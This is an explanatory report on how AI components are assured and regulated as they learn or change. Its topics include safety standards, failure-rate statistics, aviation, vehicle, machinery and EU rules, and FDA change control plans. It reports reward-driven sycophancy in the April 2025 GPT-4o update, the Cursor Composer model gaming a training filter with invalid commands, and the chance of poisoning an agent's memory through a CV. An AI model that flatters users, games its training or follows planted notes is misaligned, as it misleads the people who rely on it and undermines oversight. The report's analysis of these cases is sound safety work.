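TR 5469 sorts AI components by whether engineers can justify them with known methods. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as tests designed around each hazard. For Class III, the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can span several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The report's example scheme allows only models that stop learning before use, unless the AI is kept separate from the safety function.

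TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, according to the project description in *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Two older car standards cover faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake (ISO 26262), and systems that work as intended but meet situations they can't handle (ISO 21448). ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both problems in AI components, including output that isn't good enough even though nothing has broken. The first edition is still current, though ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it.

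UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around the safety case. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A standards shop still listed that edition as the most recent in mid-2026. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the older car standards are insufficient for higher levels of automation and that UL 4600 helps fill the gap.

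AMLAS, the method behind the stop-sign example, comes from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and a failure at one stage sends the team back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for models that learn from labelled examples before release, and they say large language models are not its main concern. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error.

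All four documents help engineers organise evidence about a learned component, but they can't supply that evidence. For rare failures, engineers need a very large amount of it.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, set that chance to 5%:

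(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A tester therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and about three billion to show that it is below 1 in a billion.

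Suppose people use the product 50,000 times a month. If it never changes and never fails, it reaches 300,000 failure-free uses after six months. If the supplier replaces it every month and the count restarts with each version, the supplier can never use operating data to show a failure rate below 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. Even after ten years without a failure, the supplier could not show from this data that the current version meets the 1-in-100,000 target. Tests before release could provide the remaining evidence, but each version would need another 250,000 failure-free trials.

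The test is also hard to pass. Even a product whose true failure rate is half the permitted maximum has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs roughly 474,000 trials in total.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. Sixty frames of the same stop sign are much closer to one trial than to 60, because whatever hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. The last assumption fails for the hiring tool. A crash may reveal that a car ran a stop sign, but an employer seldom learns that it rejected the best applicant, so a month without known failures doesn't show that there were none.

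### When evidence can carry over to a new version

Safety regulators don't normally extend a product's approval to a changed version automatically. The National Academies note that most of the regulators' standards require makers to control changes, then test and recertify the system. Much of the safety case can still apply after an update. If the use is the same, so are the hazards, the required braking distance and most of the test scenarios. The evidence for a barrier that contains no learned model also remains valid. For example, if ordinary code limits the dose an infusion pump can deliver, a new model that recommends doses does not weaken that limit, provided nobody has changed the code or its connection to the pump. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make safety depend as much as possible on parts that stay the same.

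Test results for the model are harder to carry over, since retraining can change its behaviour anywhere, but the provider can test the new version on old cases. Suppose the provider has logged 600,000 uses in which the old version never failed, and the new version gives a different answer in 1% of them. Where the two versions agree, the new one is right because the old one was, so experts only have to examine the other 6,000 cases. If they find no failures, the new version has 600,000 trials without a failure before it is deployed, which puts an upper bound of 1 in 200,000 on its failure rate.

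The reasoning works only if the new version has not learned from those cases. A provider that retrains every month on last month's logs would be testing the model on its own training data, where it will do better than on fresh inputs. The provider therefore has to keep some logged cases out of training. At 50,000 uses a month, setting half aside would give it 300,000 test cases after a year, just enough to support the 1-in-100,000 claim. It also can't keep trying candidates on the same cases until one passes, because that would in effect fit the model to the test. Paterson and colleagues keep the verification data separate from the development team for this reason.

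Replaying old cases also works only if they still resemble current use, and it misses how a model changes its surroundings. If a car brakes earlier than its predecessor, the traffic around it will be different a second later, so its maker also needs simulation and road tests. Replay is much better suited to a system that reads scans or classifies documents.

### From "safety by design" to legal duties

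Article 9 of the EU AI Act turns much of the classical method into law. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This is nearly the order of remedies in IEC 61508. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

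The article covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it applies to the hiring tool. The method is harder to use there. Engineers can estimate how often a car will miss a sign and compare that rate with a human driver's, but no regulator has set a tolerable rate of wrongful rejections. The provider will choose its own threshold, at least until a standard sets one.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must make the system resilient to errors, which may include having backup or fail-safe plans. The provider must also guard against attacks, such as tampering with the training data, and against feedback loops if the system keeps learning. Both articles take effect with the Act's other high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed.

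South Korea's Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold set by government decree, regardless of how they are used. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole life cycle, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A small model that controls a dangerous machine is far below the threshold, so it falls under the separate duties for high-impact AI or under the law for that machine.

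In the United States, the OMB's minimum practices require federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, and the tests must reflect the results expected in the real world. An agency that buys a closed product and has no access to the model must still test it another way, such as by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

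None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests. That is reasonable for laws covering everything from exam marking to power grids, but it lets providers meet the same risk-management duty with very different amounts of evidence.

### Do these duties reward paperwork?

Critics of such rules object that companies will produce documents instead of improving safety. A British case supports them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and missed the danger that destroyed it. The market can encourage the same attitude. An interviewee in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*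 described the "initial appeal" of being able to say "I got some stamp".

Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod review could show what had gone wrong partly because it had a written argument to examine. A company with no safety case may have made the same mistakes and left no record of them. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, accept that some uncertainty will always remain for complex AI systems. They want developers to revisit the argument repeatedly and be open about how strong each claim is.

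That is good advice, but it relies on developers to find fault with their own work. The National Academies propose that an independent, publicly funded body collect reports of crashes and near misses, publish its analysis, and vary the test scenarios so that makers can't tune their systems to pass. They also want makers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used.

The paperwork objection is most convincing where a company can comply by having a plan, as with much of the risk management these laws require, and weaker where the company must commit to a figure that later events could contradict. A supplier that replaces its model every month can easily redate its safety file each time. An authority could learn more by asking how many independent trials the current version has passed, and how many of the test cases were in its training data.

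## Learning after deployment: frozen, versioned and continuous

A supplier that replaces its model every month at least knows when the model changes and can test the new version first. Other systems change a little with every use, or in ways that their suppliers don't count as changes. Regulators have tried to define these systems, because an approval means little if nobody can tell whether the approved system is still the one in use.

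### Locked, versioned and continuously learning systems

*Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 FDA discussion paper, gives a much-quoted definition of a locked algorithm. Such an algorithm always returns the same output for a given input, and using it does not alter it. The manufacturer can still manually replace a locked algorithm with a newer one, which is then also locked.

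The paper contrasts this with an adaptive algorithm, which changes its behaviour through a defined process with two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm determines how to change, for example after new cases are added to its training data. In the updating stage, the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can test the new version between the two stages, but the FDA also allowed for a fully automatic process. "Adaptive" therefore covers both models that engineers periodically retrain and check and models that change without human oversight.

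In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) reserve "adaptive" for models that change in distinct steps, triggered by something like a fall in performance or a large new batch of data. A continually learning model, in their usage, treats incoming data as a stream and updates itself with each case or task. The FDA's own glossary, however, gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning. It is clearer to call the first kind "versioned" and the second "continuous", and to distinguish them by whether a person decides to release each change.

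The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets a system's behaviour change during use. Because of the word "may", a spam filter that stopped learning before release is still an AI system. The phrase helps determine what the Act covers, while other articles set the duties for systems that do adapt. It is also a poor description of the hiring tool, whose behaviour changes only when the provider installs a version retrained elsewhere.

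All these definitions are easier to apply if one writes down what an output depends on:

output = *f*(input, parameters, stored content, settings)

Stored content means any documents or notes the system consults, and settings include thresholds and standing instructions. A system is locked in the FDA's sense if everything except the input stays fixed and *f* involves no chance. Engineers who call a model "frozen" usually mean only that the parameters are fixed, so the system's stored content and settings can still change. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question even when nothing about them has changed.

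### Hard cases

| Case | What changed | Which rule would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a growing document store | Stored content | EU test of substantial modification, if the provider had not foreseen the change |
| Agent that writes notes to itself | Stored content, differently for each customer | Probably none, unless monitoring picks up the effect |
| Recommender retrained every night | Parameters | EU platform audits, once a year |
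| Deployer moves a threshold | Settings | Medical device rules; for hiring, mainly monitoring |
| Supplier updates without notice | Parameters or settings | Supply agreements required by the AI Act |
| Frozen model in a changing population | The inputs only | Monitoring duties |

The EU duties for high-risk systems in this table start only in December 2027 or later.

Many companies connect a frozen model to a searchable store of documents. If a hospital's assistant answers questions about drug doses from a folder of guidelines, adding a revised guideline can change its answers, as the hospital intends. Nobody has retrained the model, but a wrong document could do as much harm as a bad training run. The FDA's criteria for software changes handle this fairly well because they are based on effects. A maker may need a new submission if a change significantly affects clinical performance or adds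 a risk of significant harm, whichever part of the product changed. Under the AI Act, the provider could argue, as with monthly retraining, that it had foreseen the change.

Agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a calendar, are a harder case. Some agents save a short note to a file when they finish a task. At the start of the next task, the software adds the relevant notes to the text the model reads, and they influence what it does. A recruiting agent might record that a manager turned down three candidates who had changed jobs often. From then on, it might rank such candidates lower for that manager, even though its parameters haven't changed since release.

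By the Commission's explanation, this agent arguably has adaptiveness, because it gives different results for the same input after a period of use. It also learns without a human deciding each step. If a thousand employers rent it, after a few months there will be a thousand different systems with the same version number, and testing the supplier's copy will reveal little about any of them. People can read the agent's notes and delete the bad ones, which they can't do with parameters. But somebody has to check the notes, and an outsider who gets a sentence into the file, perhaps through a CV that the agent summarised, can also influence later decisions.

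A video recommender retrained every night is versioned if engineers test each new model and can hold it back, and continuous if the new parameters go live automatically. The frequency of retraining does not affect this distinction. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks and undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and to assess risks before launching functions likely to have a critical impact. The 2026 amendments make those assessments the starting point for supervising AI built into such platforms. Nightly retraining does not launch a new function, so an annual audit might examine only one of the 365 models produced that year.

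Changing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model. If the employer using the hiring tool raises its threshold from 5 to 5.5, applicant B, who scored 5.1 in February, loses the interview even though the model is identical. In a medical device, a similar change would alter the balance between missed diseases and false alarms, and the maker would have to consider whether it significantly affects performance. An employer that changes the threshold within the provider's instructions has probably not modified the system under the AI Act.

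When a supplier replaces one tested version of a model with another without notice, the customer sees only that the product has started to behave differently. Researchers have measured such shifts in commercial models. The AI Act obliges companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The agreement helps with unannounced changes only if it requires the supplier to give notice, and the provider has to negotiate that term.

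In the last case, a hospital starts serving a new district with older patients, and the model makes more mistakes even though nobody has modified it. A rule triggered by modifications would not apply. The AI Act will require providers to monitor systems after sale. The Commission was going to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, but under the 2026 amendments it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

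### The argument for freezing

The case for banning learning after approval has four steps:

1. An approval covers the system that the regulator examined.
2. A system that learns becomes a different system.
3. The approval therefore does not cover what it has become.
4. Nobody may put an unapproved system to a regulated use, so an approved system must not learn.

Product law normally works this way, and the statistics of testing support it, because a system that changes after every use never stays the same long enough to build up a reliable test record.

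The second step is too broad. Retraining can shift every parameter slightly without altering any output that matters, and changing a threshold can reverse thousands of decisions without any learning. If every change made a new system, the hospital would need fresh approval for each guideline it added to the folder. Regulators avoid this by asking whether a change is significant, so someone has to judge each one.

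The fourth step is incomplete because a regulator can also approve a process of change instead of a single result. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024), the FDA's change control plans can cover devices ranging from mainly locked to continuously updated.

Regulators approve a medical device because it performs well enough on a certain kind of patient. A more serious difficulty is that this can stop being true even if the device doesn't change. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) lists what changes around an imaging model: the scanners and their settings, the image reconstruction software, the patients and how diseases present. A frozen model can't adjust to a new scanner as a radiologist does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*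 (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it, so tests before release can't cover everything that happens afterwards.

Davis and colleagues measured this decay in a 2017 study of American veterans' hospitals. They fitted several models to predict kidney injury and followed them for nine years without updating them. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but as kidney injury became less common, they increasingly overestimated the risk. A doctor who treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would have treated more and more people needlessly, though one who used only the ranking would have noticed little.

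Freezing can also last far longer than intended. González and colleagues report that re-approval was slow and expensive, and that in July 2023 only seven of 35 European certification bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year. They cite a finding that only 2% of AI devices authorised by the FDA had reported an update with new data. The article acknowledges that many of these devices had been on the market for only a few years and had not yet deteriorated badly, so the lack of a reported update does not prove that a device had become dangerous.

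Defenders of freezing reasonably reply that it makes problems easier to investigate. If a locked model's results get worse, investigators can look for the cause in the patients, the equipment or the way people use it, whereas a continuously learning model may also have changed itself.

Further training can also erase what a model learned earlier, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If a hospital buys a new scanner and trains the model only on images from it, the model may get worse at reading images from the old one. The usual remedy is to store some earlier cases and mix them into each new round of training, but data protection law may require the hospital to delete them. Burgon and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning new things and keeping old ones. A model that is updated rarely, on large and varied data, can safely learn more from each update, while one that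 is updated often risks adapting to every temporary change in its patients.

Users may teach a system things its maker never wanted it to learn. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. People sent it racist messages, it repeated them, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

These replies are much stronger against continuous learning than against versioned updates. A maker that releases updates as versions can test each new model and check for forgetting and hostile data before release, and the model then stays fixed for as long as that version is in use. The argument for freezing shows that a change should pass a test before it affects anyone, but it doesn't justify leaving an outdated version running for ten years.

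### Aviation: a learned system may fly, a learning one may not yet

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A designer of learned AI may collect data in flight and use it to train a better version, but each version must go through safety assurance before it flies. The time this takes limits how often the designer can update the system. The agency accepts that this limit is a drawback as well as a safeguard, because data from service can reveal a fault that should be corrected quickly.

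The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of an AI system that keeps learning after deployment, so assurance would have to address the learning itself. The agency does not yet know how to do this. It suggests that new regulations might be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or recurring certification. It gives the subject a low priority and in 2024 expected it to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years.

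Even learned systems are difficult to certify. Aviation engineers trace each requirement for a part back to a requirement for the whole aircraft, but they can't trace a network's parameters this way. The FAA therefore wants to gain experience first with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have minor effects. It thought methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research that ran until 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

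The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. They cover systems that assist people and systems that work together with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each branch of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA's earlier guidance for machine learning dealt with models that developers train beforehand and freeze when they seek approval. Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic are therefore working out how to certify versioned systems and have postponed continuous learning.

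### Road vehicles: approving the update

Rules for automated vehicles regulate how software changes are delivered. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, requires carmakers to run a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the carmaker must seek an extension of that approval or a new one. An identification number for the approved software lets inspectors check which software a car is running.

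The Regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. This definition suits a company that gathers driving data from its fleet, trains a new model at headquarters and sends it to every car. It suits a car that learns on the road much less well, because the car would change its own parameters with no package to assess. After a month, no two cars of the same model would be alike. The definition doesn't forbid such learning, but a maker would struggle to show that its cars still match the approved type.

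The United States has no comparable approval, so the argument about freezing cannot start from one there. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal road safety agency can demand a recall if it finds a defect. A recall for a fault in driving software usually consists of a new version sent over the air.

### Machinery: learning inside fixed limits

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, regulates learning more directly than any of these. It requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Its safety requirements add several duties:

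- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way intended.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if this could create a hazard.
- The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must stay available for a year.
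- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Under these rules, a robot arm that packs boxes may keep learning faster routes between the shelf and the belt, as long as ordinary code limits its speed and force and keeps it inside its cell. The assessor examines and approves those limits, which learning cannot change, so the approval stays valid whichever route the arm later takes. This answers the first step of the argument for freezing.

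The FAA is studying a similar idea for aircraft, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler backup when the AI's output goes out of bounds. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. The backup is probably safe but slow or wasteful. In both cases, the method needs a boundary that engineers can measure. They can measure a robot's speed, but no one can define a boundary for acceptable rankings of job applicants and let a hiring tool learn freely within it.

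The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the term's scope is also unclear. It could cover only components that keep learning in use, or any component whose behaviour came from training, including a camera system frozen at the factory. Manufacturers of frozen systems have an interest in the narrower reading, which could exempt them from the outside assessment.

The 2026 amendments leave these provisions unchanged. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery law will cover logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but they need not apply until August 2028. For up to eighteen months, the rules on self-evolving behaviour will therefore be the main AI-specific safety law for machines in Europe. The amendments also list the types of AI that assessment bodies can apply to examine. "AI systems that learn from their environment" have their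 own code, so a body competent to test frozen image classifiers will not automatically be entitled to assess classifiers that learn.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing each version before release can miss problems if the tests are inadequate, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In one widely shared exchange it praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

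OpenAI published a detailed explanation of what had happened on 2 May. After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning. It produces answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

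Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours candid answers up to a weight of one third. Slightly above that, it favours flattering ones in every conversation where the scores follow this pattern. Each component can look harmless when engineers test it alone.

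The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the model had learned from users' approval and a trial measuring that approval was bound to favour it.

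By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the model's parameters. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

GPT-4o was a versioned system. OpenAI tested the update and chose to release it, but it still spread a tendency to flatter, learned from users, across a service used by hundreds of millions of people. Versioning helped afterwards because OpenAI knew which release had caused the problem and could go back to an earlier model. A continuously learning chatbot might have drifted into flattery over several months, with no date to investigate and no obvious version to restore.

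No regulator had approved GPT-4o for general conversation, so there was no approval that could lapse. Users noticed and reported the model's flattery because it was blatant, and they might have mistaken a milder form for politeness.

### What learned from use in 2026

Recommendation systems come closest to continuous learning on a large scale. In 2022, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described a recommender that trains on people's clicks as they arrive and sends new parameters to the live service within minutes. Fast updates help because tastes and videos change by the hour, and a poor suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time.

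Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, reported in March 2026 that it trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to its edits and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It runs a set of tests before each release, so Composer is still versioned by the definition above, though no outside examiner could test new versions that quickly. Cursor also reported a fault similar to OpenAI's. Its training software discarded any case in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers corrected this by counting such cases as failures.

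The large chatbots learn slowly through training and immediately through memory. OpenAI and Anthropic train later models on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, and the results reach users months later in a new release. As for memory, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code keeps notes for itself in text files. These products' parameters stay fixed between releases while the stored content changes daily, which makes the agent with notes the most common of the hard cases.

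*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 300 works on medical agents published up to June 2026. It describes clinical self-evolution, in which an agent improves by interacting with its surroundings, as an aspiration rather than a solved problem. The reasons are partly technical, but a hospital product also needs approval. Video feeds and programming assistants do not, and neither did most of the systems that learned fastest from their users in 2026.

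## Approving future changes in advance

A regulator can approve some future changes to a product when it approves the product itself, instead of forbidding changes or reviewing every new version. The maker describes what it intends to change, how it will test the result and what counts as a pass. A version that passes can go into use without another review.

The best-developed example is the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Without one, a significant change to an authorised device generally requires a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA proposed the plans in its 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress gave them a legal basis for all kinds of medical devices.

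The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps them. Neither version is binding, and officials stressed in an FDA webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. Smaller changes need no plan because the maker only has to document them.

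### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA prefers a few specific changes that the maker can test. For example, the maker might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, support scanners from other manufacturers, or add an input such as the patient's age. The changes must not alter what the device is for. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

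The description must also specify whether a person or the software itself will implement each change. The guidance covers both manual and automatic updates, so in principle a medical device could keep learning in use. The FDA considers automatic updates more complex and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change. Software would also have to run the tests and withhold any version that failed.

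The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect and label new cases, and how it will keep test cases away from training.
- **Retraining.** It identifies what may change in the model and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Evaluation.** It fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. If a version fails for reasons the maker cannot resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
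- **Release.** It describes how the update will reach users, how they will learn what has changed, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

Each new version has to be compared with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a device detects 90% of disease cases and each new version may detect up to two percentage points fewer than the previous one. With only that comparison, five updates could each lose two points and pass, lowering detection to 80%. If the same limit also applies to the comparison with the original, the second update fails because it would lower detection to 86%.

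The third part is the impact assessment. The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the planned tests address those risks, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all.

### From plan to update to new submission

The FDA illustrates the process with an imaginary tool that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients who have feeding tubes. If a tube seems to be in the wrong place, the tool moves the image up the radiologist's queue. The maker's plan lists two changes, retraining the model to detect more misplaced tubes and making the tool work with additional X-ray machines. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the tool detects 85% of misplaced tubes and the target is 90%.

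The maker collects new images, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. The new version detects 90% of misplaced tubes and works as well on the new machines as on the old ones. The maker updates the labelling, documents the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA. If detection had risen only to 87%, the maker could not have released it under the plan, even though it would have been better than the old version.

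Next, the maker uses the same images to teach the tool to recognise a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker needs a new submission because the plan did not mention it. Equal accuracy does not prove that the function is safe. For example, the two kinds of alert would now compete for the top of the queue, and nobody at the FDA has considered which should come first.

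A maker can also depart from its plan while making a listed change. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method to establish the right answers for its tests. The company probably needs a new submission too. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally unlawful.

### A real update: Fibresolve

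Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also uses age, sex and how much air the patient can forcibly breathe out. If any of these is missing, the product uses the first version instead. Several of the researchers work for the maker, Imvaria.

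They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity, the share of those 83 that the software detected, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of the other patients that it correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new version corrected eight of the old one's errors and made two new ones.

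These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The maker had to show, with statistical confidence, that neither measure had fallen by more than ten percentage points and that the device still met its original minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Ten points is a wide margin, because a device whose sensitivity fell from 41% to 31% would miss about a quarter of the patients it used to detect. However, a version that bad would rarely pass the test.

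Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise and is much cheaper than a new clinical study. None of the 300 patients was in the training data, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation on new patients.

### Why few makers have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers found all four recommended elements (a list of changes, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment) in 72% of the plans.

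Outsiders learn little from public documents about how a device will be kept up to date. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers 34 radiology devices with such plans, and none of their public summaries included continuous monitoring of performance or a level of decline that would trigger retraining. These details may still be in the files the FDA reviewed, because makers can keep trade secrets out of the public documents.

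Timing explains some of the low uptake. The FDA finished its guidance after most of the three years that Dabek and colleagues studied had passed, and it cleared 22 of the 34 radiology devices in 2025. MiRa Jacobs, an FDA official, described the plans as still in their early stages, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*. Inexperience seems a less likely cause, because companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans. Dabek and colleagues conclude that there are "unidentified barriers".

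The rules may discourage companies from submitting a plan for several reasons. A company has to work out future changes and tests while it is still trying to get its first version onto the market. If the FDA finds a fault in the plan that the company cannot fix, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised, so the plan is easy to give up. Changing an approved plan generally requires a new submission, which the plan was supposed to avoid. A company without a plan also avoids the risk of failing to follow it.

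Some companies may not intend to retrain their products. González and colleagues noted that few AI devices had reported an update with new data, and a plan is of little use to a company that never updates. Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons matters, but about 95% of the devices in the study need a new submission for any significant change.

### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

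Japan introduced a similar procedure in 2020, before the American statute. A maker asks the regulator to confirm its plan for changing a device, then notifies the regulator of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. Health Canada's February 2025 guidance lets a maker of machine-learning devices include such a plan in its licence application. Changes within the authorised plan do not need a licence amendment.

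The British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for such plans in 2023. The principles call for clearly defined changes that the maker can verify, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. They helped align the three countries' approaches, but British device law had no equivalent of the American statute at the time.

### Europe's test: substantial modification

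The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems of all kinds, including hiring tools. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if:

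- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

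If a customer makes a substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. In the new assessment, the customer does not have to repeat tests for aspects the change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to product law.

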